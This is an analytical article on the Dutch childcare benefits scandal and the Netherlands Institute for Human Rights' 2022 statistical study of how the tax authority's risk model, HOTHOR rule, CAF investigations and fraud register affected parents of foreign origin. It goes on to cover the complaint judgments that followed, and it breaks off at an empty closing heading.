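# Jacobine Geel and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

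## The scandal, the Institute and how parents were selected for checks

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the Dutch tax authority treated parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefit, often because of a small administrative error and sometimes when there was no error at all. By the usual estimate, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019, and it demanded tens of thousands of euros from many of them. Press reports brought the affair to wide attention in September 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and on 15 January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over it.

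The inquiry did not settle whether everyone was treated equally harshly. One reason to doubt it was that Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, found that almost half of the applicants whom the state had recognised as victims were born abroad. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, "the Institute"), chaired by Jacobine Geel, investigated the question after several dozen parents complained to it of discrimination. *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), its preliminary study, contains a statistical comparison and describes how the checks worked.

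### How an advance became a debt

Parents in the Netherlands pay for childcare themselves, and the state refunds part of the cost to those who work, study or follow a civic integration course. Poorer households get a larger share back, up to 96% for the lowest incomes and 33.3% for the highest, according to Amnesty International's *Xenofobe machines* (2021), a study of the tax authority's algorithm. The benefits office (Belastingdienst/Toeslagen), the part of the tax authority that ran the scheme, paid the money in advance, based on the parents' own figures for income, hours of care and hourly rate. It set the final amount after the year ended, once it had the income tax assessment, and in some circumstances it could reopen a decision for up to five years. Parents had to report changes and carried the risk of any mistake.

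Under such a system some parents will always owe something back, but the size of the demands ruined people. The benefits act originally required the office to recover the whole amount due, with no power to reduce it, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading until October 2019. According to Amnesty International, the office could reclaim everything if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if a parent paid their own contribution late or not in full. For example, a family with €15,000 of childcare costs and the maximum refund would receive €14,400 and have to pay the remaining €600 itself. If it paid €100 too little, the office could demand back the full €14,400.

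Low-income parents had received the most and so owed the most. Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. By mid-2021 some 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, more than the 26,000 above because this figure is based on self-reporting.

### The Institute and its chair

The Institute operates under the *Wet College voor de rechten van de mens* (2011), whose stated purpose is to protect human rights, including the right to equal treatment, and promote compliance with them. The act also implements a 1993 United Nations General Assembly resolution on national human rights institutions.

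Besides advising on human rights, the Institute judges individual complaints of discrimination. Its judgments are not binding, so it cannot order the benefits office to pay a parent or change a procedure. It can demand data, however, and did so from the benefits office. The complaints it can judge roughly cover work, access to goods and services, and social protection. Childcare benefit falls under social protection, where the law lets the Institute consider only discrimination based on race. This restriction is important to the question of nationality.

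Geel came to the Institute without a legal background. She studied theology at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, presented programmes for the broadcaster NCRV and from September 2013 chaired GGZ Nederland, the trade association for mental health and addiction care, according to a profile by the speakers' bureau Speakers Academy. She also had some experience with compensating people harmed by a public body. The city of Tilburg had made unemployed people sand trains coated with paint containing chromium-6, a carcinogen, and Geel chaired the committee overseeing the compensation scheme, which offered about 800 people €7,000 each, as Skipr's *Jacobine Geel leidt uitvoering chroom 6 regeling* reported.

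### Direct and indirect distinction

Dutch equal treatment law uses the neutral word "distinction" (*onderscheid*) because some distinctions are lawful. A direct distinction means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as when an employer turns down an applicant because she is pregnant. Direct distinctions are illegal unless a statute provides an exception.

A rule makes an indirect distinction when it looks neutral but particularly disadvantages people with a protected characteristic. For example, Italy once required firefighters to be at least 1.65 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. Such a rule is still allowed if whoever applies it can show that it serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for achieving that aim, and does not disproportionately harm the people affected.

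The Institute applied this to benefit checks in 2016, when it ruled on complaints from four men of Somali and Ethiopian descent whom a municipality had investigated over their welfare payments. Several claimants lived at their address, which was reason enough for a check, and the Institute found that descent had played no part for three of the men. The municipality had gone on to investigate the fourth man for fraud, and the file contained a remark that Somalis were known to draw Dutch benefits while living in England. The Institute held that this was a direct distinction and, since no exception applied, a forbidden one. The written remark made the case easy to decide, but a parent whose file had been picked out by an algorithm had no such evidence.

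### From application to manual review

The benefits office built most of its selection tools during a political drive against fraud. From 2011 it focused more on catching abuse, and it did so even more after the so-called Bulgarian fraud, in which a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes this history in its July 2020 report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which is also the best account of how the algorithm worked.

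Every application, and every change to one, first went through an automated check. The computer calculated the benefit from the parent's figures and drafted a decision. Once a month, the office turned the drafts into formal decisions and paid the advances. Simple rules picked out some files for an official to handle by hand, such as applications with no income filled in or two applications for the same child. This stage normally caused no problems for parents whose applications were complete and consistent.

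From 2013, the office also used a risk classification model alongside these rules. Staff trained it on past applications that the office had judged correct or incorrect, and the more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model used a few dozen indicators, including the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. A scorecard assigned points to each indicator, and the total gave a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff told the Data Protection Authority that the 100 highest-scoring applications each month went to an official. The office wrote that, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8 went to an official, topped up with the highest-scoring applications below 0.8.

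The stated purpose was reasonable, because catching an error at the advance stage spares the parent a large repayment later. But the official who received the file could not see which indicators had produced the score, and so could not have told the parent. In the meantime, the office could hold back the advance and ask for proof while the parent still had childcare bills to pay.

HOTHOR, short for "high benefit, high risk", was much cruder. It was one of a set of search rules that staff ran at intervals, and it selected awards for an extra check based only on their size, either while the office was paying advances or when it set the final amount. Awards are larger for parents with lower incomes, more children or more hours of care, so the rule would tend to select poorer and larger families. It did not refer to origin, but it may still have affected parents of foreign origin more than others,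 and the concept of indirect distinction is meant for this kind of effect.

Most of the checks the Institute studied, measured by the number of people checked, took place at the final award, when the office compared the advance with the year's actual figures. The computer made most corrections automatically. When it could not complete the calculation, the office asked the parent, the childcare centre or another agency for information, or gave the file to an official.

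In a manual review, an official might only compare some figures without contacting anyone, or might phone the parent, send a letter asking for documents or invite the parent to a counter. If the official approved the application, the office released the payment and any arrears. If not, it could stop the benefit and demand back what it had already paid. Amnesty International adds that officials could mark a parent as a fraudster however small the error, and that the office consistently refused to say which document it thought was missing.

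### The investigations of childminding agencies

Parents could also come under suspicion because of someone else's conduct. The CAF programme, which ran from 2013 to 2018, targeted organised fraud by investigating childminding agencies, the intermediaries between parents and childminders. An investigation started from a signal such as hours that did not add up, too many children at one childminder, incomplete contracts, or logins for several people from one internet address. Staff then searched the benefit databases for the parents concerned, put the results in a spreadsheet and, if the signal seemed worth pursuing, wrote a short internal report known as a quick scan. They asked the parents to prove that they were entitled to the money.

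A case involving an agency in Eindhoven first exposed the approach. Visits to sixteen of its childminders produced no evidence of fraud, but in April 2014 the authority classed 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters. Almost all of them held two nationalities. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of these families as disproportionately harsh in 2017, more than a year before the affair became national news.

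### Repayment, the label and the fraud register

If a check went against a parent, the office demanded repayment. It could add a fine of up to €5,514 for failing to answer a request for information, or of up to 100% of a debt it attributed to intent or gross negligence. Parents were expected to pay at once, but any parent could instead repay in 24 equal monthly instalments. Those who could not manage the instalments could ask for a plan based on what the household could afford. Parents who still did not pay got a reminder, then a formal warning, then a writ. After that, the tax authority could take money from a bank account, have an employer withhold wages or seize possessions.

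Parents labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence (*opzet/grove schuld*) could not get a repayment plan based on their means. Amnesty International writes that they could not pay in instalments at all, but the Institute, which traces each step to the collection rules, writes that they could still repay in the standard 24 monthly instalments. For many families this made little practical difference, because a debt of €30,000 over 24 months comes to €1,250 a month.

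The office was supposed to show that a parent had acted on purpose or with gross negligence before it applied the label. At least from 2012 to 2019, it also applied the label automatically to anyone above a threshold amount. Amnesty International, drawing on the parliamentary inquiry, gives two thresholds: more than €10,000 a year in benefit received, or more than €3,000 to repay. The office used the €3,000 threshold to clear a backlog of thousands of requests for payment plans. It therefore treated a large debt as evidence of guilt, and the parents with large debts were disproportionately those who had needed the most help.

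Between 25,000 and 35,000 debtors received the label in those years. Based on a later sample, an estimated 94% of the labels were unjustified. If the sample was representative, the state denied roughly 23,500 to 32,900 people an affordable plan without good reason. The rule behind the exclusion lapsed on 1 July 2020.

The tax authority also kept a register of fraud signals, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). It listed almost 250,000 people, but far from all of them were parents receiving childcare benefit, because it covered taxes as well as benefits. Staff entered both established fraud and mere hints of fraud, and users did not always distinguish between the two. An entry could lead to closer scrutiny of a person's next application, or to refusal of an affordable payment plan or a voluntary debt settlement. The authority also used FSV data in its analyses and risk selection, so one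 unproven suspicion could help to trigger another check.

### Where nationality entered

A foreign national may receive childcare benefit only while living lawfully in the Netherlands, so the office has to know whether an applicant is Dutch and, if not, on what basis the applicant lives there. The Data Protection Authority accepted this use of nationality, but it found three others unlawful and fined the minister of finance €2.75 million for them in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

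The office kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which were irrelevant because Dutch nationality alone gives access to the benefit. The population register stopped recording second nationalities for Dutch citizens in January 2014, but the old entries stayed in the benefits system. In May 2018 the system held records of 1.4 million people with dual nationality, though the tax authority could not establish how many of them were Dutch or had applied for childcare benefit. The office finished deleting the entries for Dutch citizens on 30 June 2020.

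The risk classification model included an indicator for whether the applicant was Dutch, and not being Dutch could raise the score. The director of the benefits office stated that a high score always took a combination of indicators, and the Data Protection Authority did not find otherwise. The Data Protection Authority established that the model used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority dated its use back to 2013. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted a person with Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch. This indicator therefore did not directly cause any disadvantage that dual nationals suffered in the model's selections.

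Dual nationals were exposed in the fraud investigations because staff routinely asked for parents' nationality, including any second one. All 213 searches they ran for these investigations between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 requested nationality. In two cases in 2014, staff pulled the data of everyone with a given nationality who had applied within a certain period. One search, prompted by a signal about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, returned 6,074 Ghanaian applicants (Amnesty International's figure is 6,047). The other returned 363 Bulgarians. The tax authority argued that a shared nationality could show that a group was homogeneous, and that homogeneous groups could point to organised abuse. The Data Protection Authority reviewed the searches and quick scans and found no evidence in them that nationality helped to detect fraud.

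It judged two of the three practices discriminatory as well as unlawful: the nationality indicator in the model and the use of nationality in fraud investigations. It reasoned that the office could have used a better indicator, because being foreign does not show whether someone is entitled to the benefit. Combining nationality with registration in a Dutch municipality or a valid residence permit would have been a much better guide to entitlement, and less intrusive.

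The minister accepted the findings and agreed that this should never have happened, but the admission came late. In July 2017 the tax authority had assured the Data Protection Authority in writing that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not select on nationality. The director of the benefits office did not concede until April 2019 that this had been incorrect or incomplete. The government's position was not entirely consistent afterwards either. In August 2021 it told Amnesty International that using Dutch citizenship as a risk factor did not mean using nationality as one. Amnesty rejected the argument, and it is hard to see how it could work, since sorting people into Dutch and non-Dutch is sorting them by nationality.

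The Data Protection Authority called this discrimination by nationality but declined to call it discrimination by race. The Institute disagreed. It had to address the point because race is the only ground it can test in social protection. Dutch law defines race broadly, to include colour, descent and national or ethnic origin. The Institute reasoned that an office that uses a foreign passport to predict behaviour is no longer treating nationality as a matter of citizenship, and that a practice that especially disadvantages people of foreign origin is a distinction on the ground of race. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, *Jyske Finans* and *KV*, offer a respectable argument against this view. The court saw no ethnic distinction in rules that separated European citizens from all others, because the rules did not affect one particular ethnic group. The Institute answered that those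 cases compared different groups, and that Dutch law protects more than the European minimum anyway.

### The acknowledgement of institutional racism

The cabinet used a stronger term but applied it more narrowly. In a letter to parliament dated 30 May 2022, the state secretary for finance acknowledged that the tax authority's conduct within FSV amounted to forms of institutional racism. As the Institute describes it, the acknowledgement covered only the fraud register, not the risk classification model, HOTHOR or the CAF investigations. However, the cabinet had already conceded, in response to the parliamentary inquiry, that parents with a foreign or second nationality were more likely to be investigated.

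The cabinet made the acknowledgement, but it can be easy to misattribute to Geel or the Institute because the Institute published its study less than four months later. A footnote in the study records it as the state secretary's position. The Institute itself examined whether the office's practices made a distinction on the ground of race under equal treatment law. It could find that they did without showing that any official, or anyone who designed the policy, had meant to discriminate.

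## What the Institute's 2022 investigation measured

Parents who complained to the Institute had almost no way of showing why the benefits office had singled them out. The decisions they received did not mention origin. Parents who managed to see their own file could often tell that the office had started checking them at some point, but not what had prompted it. An appeal to the administrative courts would not have helped much either, because judges look mainly at the written grounds for a decision and not at how the office chose whom to check. The Institute therefore looked for a pattern in the records of all parents together, as it explains in its summary of the study, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*

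### Data and method

In 2021 the Institute asked for data on everyone who had received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) or in 2018 (664,036 people). It chose 2014 because many of the complaints and most of the earlier investigations concerned that year. It used 2018 as a control year because it was the last full year before the highest administrative court gave up its strict reading of the benefits act. The tax authority took about five months to deliver each of two sets of data, according to the blog of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

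Data protection rules required the records to stay inside the tax authority's systems, so the Institute's researchers worked on site, on laptops lent by the benefits office. The office also reviewed the researchers' code to confirm that it produced the results correctly, but it did not see the conclusions before publication on 15 September 2022. The accused party supplied all the data, which is an obvious weakness, but the code review makes it hard for the office to dispute the counts.

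The Institute counted people as being of foreign origin if they had only a foreign nationality, had a second nationality alongside their Dutch one, or had come to the Netherlands after 1 January 1989. It identified these immigrants by comparing their date of birth with the date they received their citizen service number. Those who had since become Dutch stayed in the group, because an official might still recognise them as foreign, for example by their surname. Everyone else counted as being of Dutch origin, including people with only Dutch nationality who were born in the Netherlands to immigrant parents. Their surnames may look just as foreign, so if the office treated some of them worse too, the study understates the gap.

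For each person, the Institute recorded whether each kind of check had selected them at least once that year. It then used a chi-square test, which assesses whether chance could plausibly explain an apparent association between two characteristics. Every comparison was statistically significant, with a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a difference. However, with over half a million people, even a trivial difference will usually be statistically significant.

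The odds ratio is more informative because it measures the size of a difference. In 2014 the office subjected 21.38% of parents of foreign origin to at least one of the checks studied, compared with 11.03% of parents of Dutch origin. The odds of a check were 21.38 to 78.62, or 0.272, for parents of foreign origin and 11.03 to 88.97, or 0.124, for parents of Dutch origin. Dividing 0.272 by 0.124 gives an odds ratio of 2.19. But the probability of a check was only 1.94 times as high for parents of foreign origin (21.38 divided by 11.03).

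The Institute writes that the office selected parents of foreign origin 2.19 times more often. This figure is an odds ratio, and describing it this way is common but slightly exaggerates the difference. For rare events, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of probabilities. In 2014, for example, the risk classification model selected 2.69% of one group and 0.33% of the other, which gives an odds ratio of 8.39 and a probability about 8.2 times as high.

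### Why the Institute called it race

The Equal Treatment Act (Algemene wet gelijke behandeling) lets the Institute test only for racial discrimination in social protection. The Institute therefore could not have used the comparison for the complaints if it had classed the difference as one of nationality, as the Data Protection Authority had done. The two bodies did not strictly contradict each other, because the Data Protection Authority was applying data protection law, and the Institute wrote that its own view did not affect that analysis.

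Two European judgments support the Institute. In *Feryn* (2008), a company director had said that he did not want to hire *allochtonen*, a Dutch word for people of foreign origin, and the EU's Court of Justice treated such a statement as direct discrimination based on race or ethnic origin. *Biao v Denmark* (2016), from the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a Danish rule that made it easier for people who had been Danish citizens for at least 28 years to bring a foreign spouse to Denmark. The rule referred only to nationality, but it favoured ethnic Danes because people of other origins had more often become citizens later in life. The court held that this was indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin.

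*Biao* is the closer parallel because it involved a nationality criterion and a single broad group of people who were not ethnically Danish, though a different court decided it under a different treaty. *Feryn* gives the Institute only limited support, because the court's wording refers to employees of a particular ethnic origin. The two judgments that count against the Institute, *Jyske Finans* (2017) and *KV* (2021), were decided on the same point.

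The Institute correctly replied that those two cases compared different groups. Separating citizens of the EU and the European Free Trade Association from everyone else puts a Polish parent in the same group as a Dutch one. But the court's reasoning seems to apply equally to "people of foreign origin", a category that includes both Germans and Ghanaians.

The Institute's fallback argument, that Dutch law protects more than the European minimum, is stronger. In 2016 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that "race" in the criminal code's provisions on insults and incitement to hatred covers people of non-Dutch origin in general. The legislative histories of both those provisions and the Equal Treatment Act refer to the definition in the UN convention on racial discrimination, so it would be odd to read the word more narrowly in equal treatment law.

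The Institute had used the same comparison before. In 2017 it judged a housing association that admitted only the children of existing members. Most of its tenants were of Dutch origin, unlike most of Amsterdam's population, so the Institute found an indirect distinction on the ground of race.

### The results for 2014 and 2018

The table gives the share of each group that the Institute found in each category. It has no CAF figures for 2018 because CAF checks no longer existed by then.

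| | 2014: Dutch origin | 2014: foreign origin | 2014: odds ratio | 2018: Dutch origin | 2018: foreign origin | 2018: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checks studied | 11.03% | 21.38% | 2.19 | 18.33% | 23.02% | 1.33 |
| Checks at the final award | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.72 | 17.82% | 21.17% | 1.24 |
| Risk classification model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 | 0.16% | 0.91% | 5.74 |
| HOTHOR | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 | 0.61% | 2.13% | 3.52 |
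| CAF | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 | – | – | – |
| Intent or gross negligence label | 0.48% | 3.25% | 6.99 | 0.05% | 0.27% | 5.08 |
| Entry in FSV at any time | 1.59% | 7.82% | 5.25 | 1.27% | 4.77% | 3.90 |

The odds ratios for checks at the final award can be calculated from the percentages. The Institute gives 1.6 and 1.19 for these checks, but those figures are ratios of the percentages, not odds ratios.

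The rarest checks had the largest ratios. CAF investigations involved about 10 in every 1,000 parents of foreign origin in 2014, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 parents of Dutch origin. Checks at the final award reached far more people and differed much less between the groups. They make up most of the combined figure, so it is much lower than the figures for the other three checks.

The overall gap shrank from 10.4 percentage points in 2014 to 4.7 in 2018 because the rate of checks rose more for parents of Dutch origin, from 11.03% to 18.33%, than for parents of foreign origin, from 21.38% to 23.02%. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the office checking more parents of Dutch origin at the final award. The risk classification model, however, selected a smaller share of both groups in 2018.

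The risk classification model counted dual nationals as Dutch, so its nationality indicator could not have raised their scores. Yet in 2014 it selected 1.43% of them, over four times the rate for parents of Dutch origin. Other indicators must therefore have raised their scores. CAF investigations involved 1.15% of dual nationals, compared with 0.81% of parents with only a foreign nationality.

The Institute calculated 95% confidence intervals and noted that none of them overlapped with 0. It should have compared them with 1, the odds ratio that means no difference. An odds ratio cannot fall below 0, so the test as described could hardly fail. The mistake does not change the result, because all the intervals it printed also exclude 1. The lowest, for all checks in 2018, runs from 1.31 to 1.35, and the widest, for CAF, from 14.06 to 18.42. Because the data cover every recipient, random error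 is a minor concern compared with the quality of some of the data.

The benefits office had never recorded the intent or gross negligence label systematically. Officials typed it into free-text notes in their own wording, and the researchers searched those notes for it. The search could miss people who had the label and include people who did not. The Institute still used the result because the difference was in the same direction in both years and, like the others, was larger in 2014.

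The label figures are percentages of all recipients, not of parents who had to repay. A parent could get the label only after a check had led to a debt, so part of the sevenfold difference may have arisen earlier, when the office chose whom to check. The figures therefore do not show that officials were seven times as likely to label parents of foreign origin as other parents with the same debt.

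The Institute looked up which of the 2014 and 2018 recipients had ever appeared in the FSV register. It did not have data on everyone in the register, and it could not tell whether an entry was related to childcare benefit or whether it came before or after the year in question. It therefore called this result only an indication.

### When a difference is large enough

Under EU case law, a practice makes an indirect distinction if it affects a considerably larger percentage of one group, but the case law gives little guidance on what "considerably" means. The Institute judged this by imagining two groups of equal size. With the odds ratio of 3.52 for HOTHOR in 2018, 78 of every 100 people selected would be of foreign origin. With the ratio of 16.10 for CAF in 2014, 94 would be. According to Equinet's post, the Institute regarded a shift of more than 25 points from an even split as considerable.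 The HOTHOR difference in 2018 was the smallest that the Institute judged by this standard, so the others also exceeded the threshold.

About 15% of the 2018 recipients were of foreign origin. (The Institute reports that 12,001 of all recipients, or 1.81%, had an entry in FSV, and the rates of 1.27% and 4.77% for the two groups average out to 1.81% only if the foreign-origin share is around 15%.) On that basis, roughly 39 of every 100 people whom HOTHOR selected in 2018 were of foreign origin, not 78, which is still far more than their share of recipients.

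The difference in checks at the final award did not meet the standard, so the Institute relied on a second rule from the case law. Under that rule, a smaller difference is enough if statistics over a long period show that it is persistent and fairly constant. This is the weakest step in the study, because the Institute had only two years of data and the gap nearly halved between them, from 6.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The direction was the same in both years and for every subgroup, which supports "persistent" better than "fairly constant".

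From these findings and earlier investigations by other bodies, the Institute concluded that there was a presumption of indirect distinction, which shifted the burden of proof to the benefits office. The Institute did not rule out direct distinction in individual cases.

### Geel's comments and the "eight times" figure

News reports on publication day gave two figures alongside Geel's comments. DutchNews' *Ethnic minority parents were treated more harshly by tax officials* (2022) reported that people with ethnic minority roots were twice as likely to be refused automatic payment and eight times as likely to be selected for further checks. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) named the risk classification model, which the DutchNews article did not, and gave the year as 2014. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher drawing on the newspaper *Trouw*, wrote that these parents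 were eight times as likely to be seen as potential fraudsters and investigated intensively.

Only the NL Times version is right. The eightfold difference matches only the study's result for the risk classification model in 2014 (2.69% versus 0.33%). In 2014, the probability for all checks together was about twice as high, and by 2018 it was only about 1.26 times as high. The Nextens wording is even less accurate, because the model sent applications to an official for manual review, which might only involve comparing some figures. The intensive fraud investigations were the CAF investigations, where the odds ratio was 16.

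A different "eight times" figure was circulating that same week. In questions published with the government's answers by the Tweede Kamer (the lower house), a member of parliament stated that Turkish Dutch people were proportionally eight times as likely to be victims of the scandal as Dutch people without a migration background. That figure refers to Statistics Netherlands' analysis of victims, so it can't be used to confirm the Institute's.

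Geel gives no figures in the quotes published by NL Times, DutchNews and Nextens. According to NL Times, she told the press that "this is the first time that we now have a detailed answer" to whether the tough approach hit people of foreign descent more often, and that it had. DutchNews quotes her as saying that there were "sufficient indications to suspect" discrimination against the parents who had complained. Nextens quotes her only on a practice that particularly affected people of foreign origin, and the figure appears in the reporter's own next sentence. Nextens also opens by stating that, according to the Institute, the tax authority discriminated. Geel's quoted words are more careful and match the study, which found grounds for a presumption of discrimination before the Institute had judged any of the complaints.

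### The cabinet's objections

Aukje de Vries, the state secretary for finance, responded for the cabinet in a letter on 28 November 2022 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). She accepted that things went wrong and called the Institute's study clear, but raised some objections to the statistics.

One objection was that the Institute might not have taken enough account of the make-up of the population receiving benefits. This is a serious point if it refers to differences between the groups such as income or family situation, but it fails if it refers only to their size, because the Institute compared percentages within each group.

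The letter also states that the benefits office holds no data on ethnicity or origin, and so could not reproduce the analysis and had not actively selected on origin, surname or place of birth. The claim that it lacked the data to reproduce the analysis is hard to reconcile with the fact that the tax authority supplied the nationalities and dates from which the Institute built its groups, and that the benefits office reviewed the code. The denial of active selection does not answer the finding, because an indirect distinction does not require selection on origin. The denial also omits nationality, which the Data Protection Authority had found the office did use.

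The objection to the FSV result was that the Institute had looked only at people who received childcare benefit in two particular years, rather than at everyone in the register, which held 270,000 people according to the letter. About 11,000 of the roughly 57,000 people who had by then come forward as victims were in the register. The objection is fair, but the Institute had already stated this limitation, and the presumption did not depend on FSV.

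Officials had considered leaving these objections out. An internal note of 3 November, in Ministerie van Financiën's *Kabinetsreactie op het vooronderzoek* (2022), said that the passage could prompt others to ask substantive questions and shift the discussion. The state secretary kept the passage and saved any further objections for the individual complaints.

The Institute had described the cabinet's May 2022 acknowledgement of institutional racism as covering conduct within FSV. In the letter, the state secretary also applies it to the selection of benefit applications for manual review. The state secretary admits that the office's methods could give several groups a higher chance of selection, including people with another nationality, people with low incomes and single people.

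### What could explain the gap

The Institute deliberately left the causes for later, because a difference between the groups is enough to establish a presumption, and alternative explanations come up when the accused party defends itself. It did run what it called a first rough analysis, splitting the parents by type of childcare, sex and number of children to see whether the gap would disappear.

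Neither the type of childcare, the parent's sex nor the number of children can explain the gap on its own. In 2014 the odds ratio for all checks was 2.77 among parents who used only childminders, 2.09 among those who used only childcare centres and 1.75 among those who used both. It was 1.89 for men and 2.16 for women, and about 2.3 both for parents with two children and for those with more. In 2018 all of these ratios were lower, between 1.23 and 1.69, but still above 1. The Institute wrote that the differences stayed practically the same, which somewhat understates the 2014 variation from 1.75 to 2.77.

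The Institute made these splits by one characteristic at a time, so they do not show what happens when several characteristics differ at once. It also published them only for all checks combined, and the combined figure mostly reflects the checks at the final award. The splits therefore reveal little about the much larger gaps in the risk classification model, HOTHOR and CAF.

The Institute also did not control for income, which is the more important omission. Parents with lower incomes receive larger awards, HOTHOR selected on the size of the award, and the cabinet conceded that people with low incomes were more likely to be selected for manual review. If parents of foreign origin had lower incomes on average, income could explain part of the gap, and possibly a large part of it for HOTHOR, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

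An income effect would not automatically clear the benefits office, because selecting parents by the size of their award could still be an indirect distinction, and the office would have to show that it needed such a rule. But the office could justify extra checks on large awards much more easily than it could explain why two parents with the same income, family and award had different chances of a check because of where they came from.

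## How the figures were used in parents' complaints

Parents could use the Institute's 2022 study to support their complaints, though it did not decide any of them. Someone who complains of discrimination normally has to start with facts that suggest it, and the study could now provide them. If the study applied to a parent, the Institute presumed indirect distinction, and the benefits office had to prove that it had not broken the law in that parent's case. Nextens reported that the cabinet had wanted to prevent this shift in the burden of proof.

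The office could dispute the study, or show that it had checked the parent for a reason unrelated to origin. It could also accept that its methods affected people of foreign origin more and try to justify them as a suitable, necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

By November 2022, 70 people had asked for a judgment, and the Institute planned to start on the substance of their complaints that December, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. Some had already waited a long time because the Institute had chosen in 2021 to investigate the tax authority first, according to *Evaluatie College voor de Rechten van de Mens*, an independent evaluation by van Dijk, Dijkzeul and de Baaij (2025). The files were also difficult, since many complaints covered several years of decisions, some of them ten to fifteen years old, and a single file could run to hundreds of pages.

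### The first hearings

The Institute held its first three hearings on 20 January, 14 April and 7 July 2023 and said it would give its judgments on 2 October. Officials summarised the cases for the state secretary a few days before that date, in a briefing note included in Ministerie van Financiën's *Tekenversie + Nazending Stand van zakenbrief* (2024). The note's account of two of the cases shows how the office defended itself.

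In one case, the parents complained about the years 2007 to 2012. They suspected that the office had picked them out because of their dual nationality or their surname. The office answered that it had come across them through their childminding agency, whose owner also had a second agency and later faced prosecution. As a further reason for 2010 and 2011, it said it had concluded that parents were minding each other's children and had found this family while looking at the others. The Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen (UHT), the agency that compensates victims of the scandal, had already found that the office acted with bias towards these parents from 2008 to 2011, and compensated them.

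The other complaint came from a man of Moroccan origin and concerned the years 2007 to 2010. The office said it had written to him for information about his childcare costs and sent reminders. It had then set his benefit to zero and reclaimed the money, probably because he had not supplied the information. The man said he had supplied it. So much time had passed that the office could no longer check, so UHT could not rule out bias. Officials had also given him the intent or gross negligence label, apparently because they believed he had not responded.

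In the second case the office also argued that the 2022 study was irrelevant. The study covered 2014 and 2018, and the risk classification model, CAF and FSV did not yet exist when the office stopped this man's benefit. The objection was reasonable, and the Institute's answer to it affected many later complaints.

### Why the defence failed

The fullest account of the outcomes is Heite and Achahbar's *Vragen van het lid Heite* (2024), a member of parliament's written questions with answers from the state secretary for finance. By October 2024 the Institute had published six judgments. In all six it found a prohibited indirect distinction on the ground of race but no direct one.

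The office's explanations did rebut the claim of direct distinction. The Institute accepted that the office had used neutral criteria for its checks, corrections and demands, and that the complainants' origin had played no part in them. But a neutral criterion is not enough to defeat a claim of indirect distinction. For example, if the office treated every client of a suspect childminding agency the same way, but nearly all of them were of foreign origin, as in the Eindhoven case, the investigation still particularly affected people of foreign origin.

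The office therefore had to justify its approach, including by proving that the approach was necessary because less drastic means would not have achieved its aim. The Institute held that it had not proved this. When a family had paid €100 too little of its own contribution, for example, the office could have reclaimed an amount in proportion to the shortfall instead of the whole year's benefit.

The office could point out that the highest administrative court had long accepted the strict reading of the benefits act. This helps to explain the size of the demands, but not how the office chose which parents to check or why it treated a debt above a threshold amount as evidence of intent or gross negligence.

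### A worked case: judgment 2024-80

In the sixth case, which the Institute decided on 23 September 2024, the office no longer disputed that it had made a prohibited indirect distinction, both in its checks and in its harsh approach to correcting and reclaiming benefit. It conceded this in its written defence, mainly on the basis of the Institute's earlier judgments in similar cases.

The office conceded that it had made an indirect distinction but contested the claim of a direct one. The Institute agreed with the office on both points. It found no indication that the office had treated the complainant differently from other people because of origin.

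The 2022 figures helped parents much less with the second claim, direct distinction, because the figures supported a presumption of indirect distinction. A parent who alleged direct distinction still needed specific evidence, such as the written remark about Somalis in the 2016 welfare case. The same six judgments could therefore look like a complete victory for either side. A news headline in October 2024 put the score at 6–0 for the parents, while the state secretary stressed that the Institute had rejected direct distinction every time.

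### How the Institute widened the presumption

At first the reversed burden of proof applied to the groups that the Institute had counted as being of foreign origin in its study. Later judgments extended it to complaints about years other than 2014 and 2018, to people whose surnames the Institute regards as foreign, and to parents of a child of non-Dutch origin.

Heite asked about the cabinet's view that the Institute had stretched the definition of indirect discrimination. State secretary Achahbar replied that the definition had not changed and that only the group covered by the reversed burden of proof had grown. She expected the Institute to find indirect distinction more often as a result, and the office to contest it less often.

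The distinction is correct, but the 2022 figures are weaker evidence for the added groups. The Institute had counted Dutch-born parents with only Dutch nationality as being of Dutch origin and put them in the comparison group, but some of them can now rely on the presumption because of their surname. The figures are also weaker evidence for the added years, because the largest differences in 2014 came from CAF and the risk classification model, which the office did not use in 2008.

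There is still a good case for extending the presumption. An official reading a file can see a surname, and a parent whose benefit stopped in 2008 has even less chance of finding out why than one whose benefit stopped in 2014. The office can also rebut the presumption, but this is hard when the records have gone, as with the man whose replies it could no longer trace. If nobody can establish what happened, the office loses because the burden of proof is reversed.

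### Direct distinction after 2024

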